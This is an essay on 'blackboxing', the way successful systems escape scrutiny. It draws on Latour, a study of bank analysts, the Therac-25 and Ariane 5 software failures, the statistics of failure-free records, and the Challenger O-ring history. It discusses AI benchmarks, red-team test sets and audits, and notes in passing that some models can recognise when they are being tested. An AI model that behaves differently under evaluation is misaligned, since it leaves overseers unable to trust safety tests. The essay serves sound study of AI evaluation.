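# Blackboxing through success and the scrutiny of capable AI systems

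## What blackboxing means

Blackboxing is the process by which people stop examining a technology because it works. The term comes from the sociology of science, and the usual definition is from the French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour, who described it in *Pandora's Hope* (1999) as "the way scientific and technical work is made invisible by its own success". Once a machine runs efficiently, people need to focus only on its inputs and outputs and can forget its internal complexity. Latour found it paradoxical that science and technology become more obscure as they succeed.

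The practical worry is about latent flaws, which are defects already in a system that have not yet caused a visible failure. If a good track record leads people to look less closely, a latent flaw can remain for as long as the record stays good. This worry is harder to dismiss for artificial intelligence, because developers only partly understand the models they train and judge them largely by how well they perform.

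Latour's own example is an overhead projector in a lecture. While it works, nobody in the room thinks about it. When it breaks down and repairers adjust a lens and tighten a bulb, the audience remembers that the projector has parts, each with its own job (and each a closed box with more parts inside). Latour described the process in seven steps. At first, the components have nothing to do with one another. People then enlist them for some goal and align them. At the sixth step the assembly becomes a black box, and at the seventh it is treated as a single point that hardly anyone notices. He called this "reversible blackboxing" because a crisis can reverse the steps.

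The reversal depends on a failure like a dead bulb, which is obvious, harmless and fixable in minutes. A wrong answer that looks right does not prompt anyone to inspect the machine that gave it.

*Science in Action* (Latour, 1987) takes the term "black box" from cyberneticians, who drew a box in place of any machinery too complex to show, and applies it to facts as well as machines. It describes John Whittaker, a computer scientist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, who in 1985 was writing programs that drew DNA on a Data General computer. Whittaker relied on two black boxes, the computer and the double helix. Five years earlier, dozens of engineers had struggled to keep a prototype of that computer running for more than a few seconds, and in 1951 James Watson and Francis Crick did not know whether DNA had two strands or three. By 1985 both boxes were closed, and Whittaker took no great risk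 in trusting them. His risks lay in his own project, a huge comparison of genetic sequences, which he could pursue without first working out the shape of DNA.

### Opaque systems and unexamined systems

People use "black box" for two conditions. A system can be opaque, meaning nobody understands how it reaches its outputs even after trying, or unexamined, meaning somebody could look but nobody does. A formula in an old spreadsheet is often unexamined but rarely opaque, while a famous AI model can be opaque even though hundreds of researchers study it.

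Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, drew this distinction for machine learning. In the field's usual sense, a classifier is a black box when even experts who have its code and training data struggle to see why it made each decision. Geiger and colleagues focused on something closer to Latour's sense, the things developers take for granted. They borrowed an example from Latour's earlier laboratory fieldwork with Steve Woolgar. Technicians normally trust a mass spectrometer to turn samples into signals. When a result is wildly unexpected, they stop taking the instrument for granted and have to ask whether it is broken or the theory is wrong, even though the instrument itself may not have changed.

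*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between models that are too complex for anyone to follow and proprietary models that are closed only to outsiders. A company can give outsiders access to its model, but access alone will not make a complex model intelligible.

A neural network can be both opaque and unexamined. It is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Developers choose the data and the procedure, but *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that they have limited influence over how the trained system solves its problem. This is also what makes such systems attractive, because they find solutions that people would probably miss. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world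 relations* (2026) goes further and argues that the results depend on the opacity, because the network computes relations among more variables than human intuition can handle. On that view, a neural network is opaque from the start, before anyone could have stopped examining it.

Carelessness can add to this opacity. Users who keep getting good answers have little reason to ask where the answers come from, and the opacity makes it harder to find out. They may not examine even the parts they could understand. Geiger and colleagues checked what papers that used machine learning to sort Twitter posts reported about the people who had labelled the training data. For some of their questions, one of the most common entries was "no information", because the papers had left out details that would have been easy to understand.

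*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes a scheme, due to Hanson, that runs in the opposite direction from Latour's. Scientific theories begin as black boxes, become gray boxes as some of their structure is understood, and end as transparent glass boxes. The two schemes can both be right, because Hanson's describes what a field knows, while Latour's describes what its users think about. Whittaker never thought about the chemistry of DNA, but he could have looked it up in a textbook, and the computer came with a manual. Nobody has written an equivalent textbook for a large neural network, so users who stop examining one can't fall back on an understanding that others have already worked out.

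### How success could reduce checking

The plainest mechanism is cost. Checking uses up the time of skilled people, and on a system that works most checks find nothing, so the expense is visible and the benefit is not. A clean record also proves less than it seems to. Suppose a flaw shows itself at random once in every 10,000 uses. A team that has used the system 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of having seen nothing wrong. Read the other way, 1,000 uses without a failure rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3 in 1,000. Even that holds only if the next uses resemble the past ones, a condition known as representativeness. (The sociologist Diane Vaughan's "normalization of deviance" is a close relative, in which people do see a warning sign and come to accept it because nothing bad has followed.)

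Perceived stakes also affect whether people accept a black box. Practitioners interviewed for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021) were often ambivalent about using black-box models, particularly when they thought the potential for harm was low. Some said they already dealt with plenty of other black boxes. One added the condition that nobody should build a model with "no idea how to tell when something goes wrong". Another had stopped using proprietary models because they were hard to inspect when problems arose. A long period without apparent problems could weaken such caution, because it makes harm seem less likely whether or not it is.

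People also build on things that work, which makes those things harder to change. Whittaker had written the double helix into thousands of lines of his program, so changing the helix would have meant changing the program. *Machine Learning practices and infrastructures* (2023) describes this as a general feature of infrastructure: people build new systems on an installed base, standard connections make the base easy to use, and people stop noticing it as its use becomes routine. Programmers who call a ready-made machine-learning tool are unlikely to discover all of its creators' decisions by trying it out. If fifty products depend on one component, anyone who reopens it may have to retest all fifty, so there will be good commercial reasons to leave it alone.

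Meanwhile, the engineers who built a system and know how it works inside take other jobs or retire, and their successors learn to operate it. In Whittaker's office, a maintenance man came every week to fix minor problems, and neither he nor Whittaker ever had to overhaul the machine. This was efficient, but neither got any practice at overhauling it, and a skill that nobody practices is likely to fade even if everyone stays in their job.

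Finally, once a system is established, the burden of proof shifts from its makers to its critics. Latour retold an episode from Watson's memoir that shows how heavy this burden can be. Watson had copied the forms of the DNA bases out of a textbook and built a scheme on them. Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer who shared his office, told him the textbook was wrong and that chemists had favoured those forms for years on little evidence. Watson first replied that several other textbooks agreed. He took the objection seriously largely because he thought that only Linus Pauling, the leading chemist of the day, knew more than Donohue about hydrogen bonds. Donohue was right, but a graduate student with the same objection might well have failed to persuade him. Geiger and colleagues treat who gets to be sceptical, and who has to suspend disbelief, as the central question about blackboxing.

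### Bankers and their analytical tools

These mechanisms are all plausible, but that doesn't show that they operate. In *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (2021), the organisational researcher Callen Anthony observed experts taking their tools for granted during a two-year ethnography of four groups in an investment bank. The bankers used software that structured and processed financial data, and Anthony examined how they satisfied themselves that an analysis was trustworthy. This is harder to do in finance than in engineering. *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (2018), Anthony's dissertation based on the same fieldwork, notes that the bankers had no physical or theoretical mechanism to check the outputs against.

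In the partitioned groups, junior bankers assembled the material and ran the tools, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. In the groups that used what Anthony called co-construction, juniors also interpreted the results, and seniors gave them feedback on their reasoning and choices. Although every group had practices for validating its analyses, both juniors and seniors in the partitioned groups routinely relied on the algorithms in their tools without understanding them. Bankers in the co-construction groups were aware of the algorithms and understood what effect they could have. This difference influenced the analyses the bankers produced. Juniors who had blackboxed their tools also developed less expertise, which affected their careers.

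Two things follow, I think fairly directly, from the design.

People can check an output carefully and still know nothing about the tool that produced it. The way a group divides its work affects whether anyone learns about the tool, since all four groups belonged to the same bank. The study compared ways of working, so it does not isolate success as the cause, and four groups in one bank cannot show how common either pattern is. It does suggest that a group can stop understanding a tool even if no one leaves, because juniors who never learn what the tool does eventually become the seniors who interpret its results.

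Banks have since added AI to the tools Anthony observed. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes an assistant at Morgan Stanley, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that answers financial advisers' questions from the firm's research and links each answer to its source documents. A later version serves the firm's investment bankers. The links make answers easy to check but don't ensure that anyone checks them. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports that people still do most of the analytical work in investment banking, with AI in support. If AI agents take over the assembly work that juniors now do, banks could drift towards the partitioned pattern, with software in the junior role.

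### The case for leaving boxes closed

Blackboxing is not a mistake in general. Alfred North Whitehead wrote in *An Introduction to Mathematics* that civilization advances by increasing the number of operations "which we can perform without thinking about them". Surgeons, for example, would have less time to operate if they had to understand the metallurgy of every scalpel they used.

The philosopher John Hardwig made the argument more exact in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), where he wrote that a person can have good reasons to believe something by having good reasons to think that other people have good reasons to believe it. Such reasons are not themselves evidence that the belief is true, but they are still reasons. Because experts know more about their field than laypeople do, it is sometimes rational for a layperson not to think a matter through alone. Software development depends on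 the same kind of trust. *Beyond transparency* (2025), which defends judging algorithms by signs of their reliability, observes that a core team typically builds an algorithm from ready-made modules that other people coded.

Hardwig's argument requires someone at the end of the chain to have checked. Blackboxing becomes dangerous when each person assumes that somebody else has checked, or when the person who checked did so years ago under different conditions. Geiger and colleagues treat blackboxing as a relation between people and the systems they rely on, and call it "not inherently problematic". The same tool can be closed to its users and open to a maintenance team, which is often sensible. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that the scientific method around an algorithm can ease or aggravate the worry about its opacity, so an opaque model is less worrying when people test its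 results independently than when they merely accept them.

### Benchmarks, interpretability and audits

Scrutiny, broadly, is any effort to find out how a system works or where it fails. For AI, much of it begins with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. *BankerToolBench*, for example, tests AI agents on the work of junior bankers from start to finish, in which they gather a company's financial figures, build projections, model the cash flows and package the results for a client. The score rates the agent's outputs, but researchers can learn little from it about how the agent produced them. How well it predicts performance on real tasks depends on how closely the test tasks match them.

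Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a model produces its outputs, and also the research that tries to find out. A researcher might look for the features of an input that drove a decision, or trace a calculation through the network's layers. This research is the most literal way to open the black box, and it could reveal that a model with an excellent score gets its answers by a method that will fail elsewhere.

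In an audit, someone independent of those who built a system examines the system or its developer against stated criteria. Auditors may run benchmarks or use interpretability methods, and can also read internal records and check whether a company ran the tests it promised. They need access, so secrecy is a more immediate obstacle for them than for the company's own staff.

For an AI system, a high benchmark score is the closest equivalent to Latour's projector working properly. If Latour was right, high scores and commercial success should weaken the demand for interpretability and audits, because the outputs already look fine.

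### Two rival predictions

Latour's account predicts that as a system's record of success grows, people will check it less, rely on older checks, and ask for more evidence from anyone who raises a doubt.

The rival prediction is that success attracts scrutiny because it raises the stakes. A widely used system can harm more people, has more money behind it and more rivals, and gives regulators and attackers better reasons to study it. *Science in Action* describes an example. Around 1980, the computer maker DEC was selling large numbers of its VAX machine. Tom West, who led the team building a competitor at Data General, had a friend let him into a building at night, where he pulled out a VAX's circuit boards and studied them for hours. DEC's success prompted this scrutiny, but it did little for VAX users, because West wanted to learn how complex and expensive the machine was and used his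 findings to help Data General.

Both predictions can be true. If use of a system grows a hundredfold while the hours spent checking it double, it gets more scrutiny in total but far less relative to its use. Attention can also shift, with more people testing the system's outputs and fewer studying its internal workings. A fair comparison therefore has to account for who is examining the system, what they are examining, and whether they can get a fault fixed. Radiotherapy machines, rockets, airliners and widely used software have histories long enough to test both predictions, and AI systems are beginning to accumulate such histories. Inquiry reports mostly cover disasters rather than uneventful successes, so cases remembered because they failed cannot show how often success misleads people.

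## Therac-25 and Ariane 5: trusted software in new conditions

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Ariane 5 was a European rocket whose first flight, on 4 June 1996, ended in an explosion after about 40 seconds. Engineers on both projects had reused software from an earlier product, where it seemed to work well. The reused software already contained the error that destroyed the rocket and the one behind two of the overdoses, but features of the earlier products had kept both errors harmless.

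### A machine without its old interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that mainly built nuclear reactors, made the Therac-25. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines. The fullest account of what went wrong is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). They worked from lawsuits and regulators' files because they could not get detailed information about how AECL had developed the software.

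AECL had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both added a computer to older accelerators that hospitals had used without one. The computer made the machines more convenient to use, but the hardware could work alone and kept its own interlocks, devices that stop the beam when something is out of place. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of these devices and relied on software for much of their job. One programmer developed this software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program and borrowing routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the borrowed routines until after the accidents.

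The Therac-20 software contained the same error that later killed two patients in Tyler, Texas. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, discovered this after hearing about the Tyler accidents. The fuses and breakers on his centre's Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week, and then gave no trouble for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the error, and that the machine's protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on. This had happened ever since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody had attributed it to the software because it looked like a problem with the fuses.

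The Therac-20's safety record therefore reflected the software and the interlocks together, but AECL kept only the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relied on precedent. It allowed the Therac-25 onto the market through a procedure in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent, in safety and effectiveness, to one already on sale.

AECL analysed the new machine's safety in March 1983. It used a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works backwards through the failures that could cause it, with a probability for each. AECL left programming errors out of the tree, on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and on machines in the field had already reduced them. The analysis also assumed that software does not wear out, and that computers make mistakes because of faulty components or random disturbances such as stray alpha particles.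 The first assumption is true, but a design error is present from the first day and can cause a failure whenever the right inputs occur. The tree did include a box for the computer selecting the wrong beam energy, which AECL gave a probability of 1 in 100 billion without justification.

### The eight-second error

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the rays. A turntable carried the equipment for both modes and rotated the right set into place. The main danger was that the strong beam could fire while the turntable was in the wrong position.

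On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. This was a common slip, since most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key past the other entries and turned on the beam. Leveson and Turner reconstructed what happened inside the software from AECL's description:

1. When the operator entered X-ray mode, the data-entry routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
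2. While the magnets moved, the program ran a delay routine several times. This routine looked for changes to the mode only while a certain flag was on, and it switched the flag off at the end of its first run. Later changes went undetected.
3. The operator reached the bottom of the screen, which marked data entry as complete. She then went back, changed the mode to electron and returned to the bottom, all within the eight seconds.
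4. A separate routine, running at the same time, read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam settings were still those for X-rays.
5. The data-entry routine finished, found data entry marked as complete and allowed the treatment to proceed. Nothing in the program compared the turntable's position with the beam settings.

The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, over an area of about a square centimetre. The radiation overwhelmed the detectors, so the screen showed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The operator was used to harmless pauses and pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later from complications of the overdose. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same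 correction with another patient, who died within a month.

The hospital had treated more than 500 patients on this machine over two years before the first accident. A slow typist would not have triggered the error, but this operator had become faster with practice. Because this error became more likely as operators gained skill, the Therac-25's early safe use was poor evidence that it would remain safe. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction, though he needed practice to type quickly enough himself. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

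AECL wrote a correction for this error, but a different one caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During setup, the program checked the turntable only if a counter was not zero. The program added one to the counter on each of several hundred passes, but the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator happened to press the "set" button on one of those passes. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL corrected the error by giving the counter a fixed value instead of adding to it.

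### How the maker answered the first reports

The first known overdose took place in June 1985 in Marietta, Georgia. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later AECL's engineers called back to say this was impossible.

In July a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a small switch that indicated the turntable's position, so it redesigned that part of the machine. It told hospitals that the new design was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", but admitted to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. The Canadian radiation authorities and a consultant to the Hamilton clinic both wanted a separate device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at the time.

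When the Yakima hospital reported a suspected overdose from December 1985, AECL replied that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury. It gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. The hospital's physicist later said the staff accepted this partly because of AECL's claim that it had made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude. After the first accident in Tyler, an AECL engineer reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. According to Hager, AECL also said it knew of no overexposures, although it certainly knew about the Hamilton accident. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none. The hospital began treating patients again on 7 April, and the second Tyler accident happened four days later.

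AECL's denials helped create the good safety record it cited. Each time it ruled out an overdose, it had one fewer accident to count, and the next hospital heard there had been no others. The hospitals had to prove the machine was at fault, and most lacked the information to do so.

Past success may explain only part of this. Leveson and Turner blame overconfidence in the software, but also the lack of any procedure for following up reports, unrealistic risk assessments and, they presume, poor software engineering. AECL might have made many of the same mistakes with a program that had no history. Still, a medical physicist they quote suggested that the industry had grown complacent after years with few serious accidents: "Perhaps, though, we have been spoiled by this success."

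The users' behaviour fits this less well. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant, and hospital physicists did much of the work of finding the errors and forcing AECL to act. They had direct reason to worry about their patients, but AECL refused to show them the source code. Their scrutiny became much more organised after the Tyler deaths, when users formed a group and began to hold meetings.

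### Ariane 5 and the number that did not fit

Ariane 5 steered with the help of an inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the system tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer about 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition command. The number was too large to fit, since a signed 16-bit integer can go no higher than 32,767. It was related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4.

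The conversion caused an error, and the specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit, which had the same hardware and software, had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer then received diagnostic data from the failed unit and treated it as flight data. It swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

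The calculation that failed helped to align the unit before lift-off and had no use in flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that they could restart a countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The project kept the feature for "commonality". The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board presumed that this reflected a view that, without a proven need, it was unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

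This was a better reason to leave the code unchanged than it may seem after the explosion. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites evidence that repairs to some large systems eventually become as likely to make the software less reliable as more reliable. Removing the alignment feature could have introduced a new error. But the team could have left the code unchanged and still checked whether its assumptions held for the new rocket.

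Engineers had examined this type of conversion and found seven variables that could cause an error. They protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because the computer's workload was limited and because they reasoned that these variables either had physical limits or left a large margin of safety. That reasoning was correct for horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in this analysis. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier was not required to test against it.

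A full simulation could still have exposed the problem. The project originally planned to include the real guidance units, but in 1992 it replaced them with software models, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the project's technical reasons for the change, such as the limited precision of the test signals, but saw a definite risk in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

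Ariane 5's reviews dealt with thousands of potential problems, and its suppliers tested the guidance unit against conditions harsher than they expected in flight. The project seems to have scrutinized one component less than the rest of the rocket because it had worked on Ariane 4. This is fairly direct evidence for Latour's prediction, although the board had to infer part of the project's reasoning.

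### Why the backup did not help

A backup protects well against random failures. If each of two units has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a flight, and the breakdowns are independent, both will fail on about one flight in a million. But a backup gives almost no protection against a shared design error, because two identical programs that receive the same inputs will make the same mistake. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the decision to shut down the processor to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Engineers had assumed that software was correct unless someone showed a fault. The board preferred to treat it as faulty until the best available methods showed that it was correct.

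Having separate teams write the two programs would help, but less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini point to experiments in which such programs failed together much more often than independent programs would. Different teams can make similar errors, and some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of these and never on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same input once in a million, but because the same inputs are hard for both, they fail together once in 10,000. The same problem arises when developers use one copy of an AI model to check another copy's work.

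### What a clean record proves

Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much a clean record can prove. Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of failing on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

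Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, is about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) introduced surgeons to this rule, which the statistician James Hanley had described in 1983. Surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, these records were still compatible with such an injury in anywhere from 0.4% to 12% of operations.

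If an AI system has completed 1,000 trials without failing, the limit on its failure rate is 0.3%. At a million actions a day, it could still fail up to 3,000 times daily. Its developers would need 3 million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one failure a day.

Safety tests of AI models are often smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applied the rule to sets of prompts that testers use to try to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate could still be 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the largest set the paper reviewed, the rate could still be 0.14%. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of giving none on a set of 313. Most of the sets were large enough to detect a rate of 1 in 100, so they are useful for finding common failures.

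The 3/n limit is a worst case, so using it as a forecast would be a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and that people should instead combine a clean record with everything else they know. In the AI example, the true number of daily failures could be 3, or none. A developer with good independent evidence that failures were rare would be right to expect far fewer than 3,000.

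Good independent evidence is hard to find. AECL's figure of 1 in 100 billion also reflected prior confidence, and it had no visible basis. The company's manager told users that it had tested the Therac-25's software for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would have ruled out only rates above about one failure in 900 hours.

### The odds of another clean period

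Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system with a clean record is likely to keep working. They assumed that failures come at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer begins with no idea what the rate is, so treats all rates as equally likely. A clean run of T hours makes high rates less believable, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed by then. Averaging over the rates, weighted by how believable each one now is, gives the chance that the system will run for another t hours without failing:

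T / (T + t)

The chance of no failure is one half when the period ahead is as long as the failure-free record, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. For a 95% chance, the record must be 19 times as long as the period ahead, so a year without failure supports that much confidence in about the next 19 days. If people use the system ten times as much next year, it will have ten times as many opportunities to fail, and its chance of another year without failure falls from one half to 1 in 11.

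Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic to start with no idea of the failure rate, so they also considered observers with prior beliefs. In their example, an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. The observer would need to have given it a 46% chance before the test, so the test would do little more than confirm an existing belief. A maker's history does not provide enough confidence either. With no prior knowledge, five successes out of five imply only a 6 in 7 chance that the next product will succeed, even if all six products are of the same kind. Some industries demand failure rates far lower than any test could confirm, and civil aviation relies on design rules and evidence about the development process where testing is not enough.

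Cheaper computing has relaxed some of these limits. Looking back after about 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers could now run very long tests in simulation. But as the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program judging the results can recognise a failure.

### The assumptions that failed

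Both formulas depend on trials that are representative of future use, and Ariane 4's flights were not representative of Ariane 5's. The number could not grow too large on Ariane 4's trajectory, so the probability of this failure was practically zero, but the same code was practically certain to fail on Ariane 5's trajectory. A thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights would have provided no evidence about the risk on Ariane 5. Relying on the duplicate unit also assumed that the two units would fail independently, which they did not.

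People had also miscounted the failures in the Therac-25's record. The software did fail on the Therac-20, but the interlocks meant that each failure only blew a fuse. AECL then removed the interlocks, so the record described a different system. When the Therac-25 gave its first overdoses, AECL explained them away. The formulas require that no failures occurred, but AECL knew only that it had accepted no reports of any. Such undercounting is common. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study which found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

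Evaluators of AI systems face the same questions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a procedure that uses repeated tests with independent inputs to certify that a system is safe to release. The procedure assumes that the mix of inputs in real use is fixed. In practice, users find new purposes for a model, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. Trials can also be difficult to count, because thirty attempts at one task are not thirty independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% means little unless the developer also states how many trials it ran, how it chose them and what it counted as a failure.

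### When a long record justifies less checking

A long record justifies less checking if neither the system nor its use has changed, if people would have noticed and reported failures, and if past uses greatly outnumber the uses now at stake. Ariane 4's engineers, for example, could reasonably leave the alignment code alone, because the rocket kept flying trajectories for which the code was safe and there was a physical reason the number could not overflow.

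Many users together can build a longer record of a product's performance than any one of them could alone. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single user will almost certainly never meet a given fault of this kind, but among 5,000 users someone will meet it about once a year. If the maker collects these reports, each user can rely on the experience of all the others. American telephone switches reportedly earned trust this way, with no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990.

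Separate protection also reduces how much anyone has to prove about the software. Under British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it with other safety mechanisms. AECL took a similar approach in its final corrections to the Therac-25, which included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. An FDA official wrote afterwards that he could not be certain that every software problem had been found, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe. Such protection can hide software errors, as it did on the Therac-20, so someone still has to investigate when it activates, for example when a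 fuse blows.

Engineers should check a system again when it or its use changes, but they need not recheck everything. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and compare these assumptions with the limits on the equipment's use. For the failed conversion, this would have meant checking one limit against the values expected on the new trajectory. Such a check is harder for a neural network, because developers can rarely read the equivalent limits from its weights, whereas anyone who read the Ariane code could see the limit. When developers put an old model to a new use, they therefore have to rely much more on tests under the new conditions.

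## The Space Shuttle: damage that came to seem normal

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger during launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board. Challenger was lost after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Similar seals had come back from earlier flights scorched or eroded. Columbia was lost after a piece of insulating foam broke a hole in its wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights. The errors in the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 had stayed hidden, but NASA's engineers saw this damage, measured it and discussed it in meetings, and each safe landing made it easier to accept.

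### A seal that was not supposed to burn

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster from steel cases filled with solid fuel and stacked end to end. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between the cases, with putty in front to keep the heat away. When the motor lit, the pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

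Thiokol based the booster on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever produced. The Titan had only one ring per joint, but its insulation fitted so tightly that the ring, unlike those on the shuttle, did not have to withstand most of the pressure. In 1982 NASA still cited the Titan's success as a reason to keep the design. Two years later George Morefield, an engineer at another booster contractor, reminded NASA that over a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure, but said he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail.

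Engineers had evidence of a problem with the joint before any shuttle flew. In a 1977 test they filled a case with water at about one and a half times the motor's pressure, and the joint opened when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two further memos, in 1978 and 1979, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either. These warnings failed before the shuttle had flown, so its later success cannot explain why. Thiokol doubted that the test mattered, and NASA had chosen the company largely because it was cheap.

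In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part with no reliable backup whose failure would destroy the shuttle. But managers at both organisations still treated the second ring as a backup in nearly all circumstances. The headquarters official who signed the waiver that allowed flights to continue later said the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had".

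### How the limit moved

By the time of Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times. The Rogers Commission's flight-by-flight record lists heat damage to a booster seal on 14 of those flights. On seven of them the damage was at a field joint, the kind between the main cases that eventually failed. (One flight's boosters sank, so nobody could inspect them.)

The first damage appeared on the second flight, in November 1981, when gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a field joint, but nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight.

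In February 1984, gas eroded O-rings in two joints on one flight. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test suggested that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. The design had allowed for no erosion, but NASA now accepted it up to a limit. It approved the next launch on that margin of about 5%, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

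The flight of January 1985 was the coldest so far, with the joints at 53°F. Gas blew past the first ring in two field joints, and in one of them heat reached the second ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". Marshall's managers heard an 18-page analysis, while NASA headquarters got a single chart that did not mention temperature.

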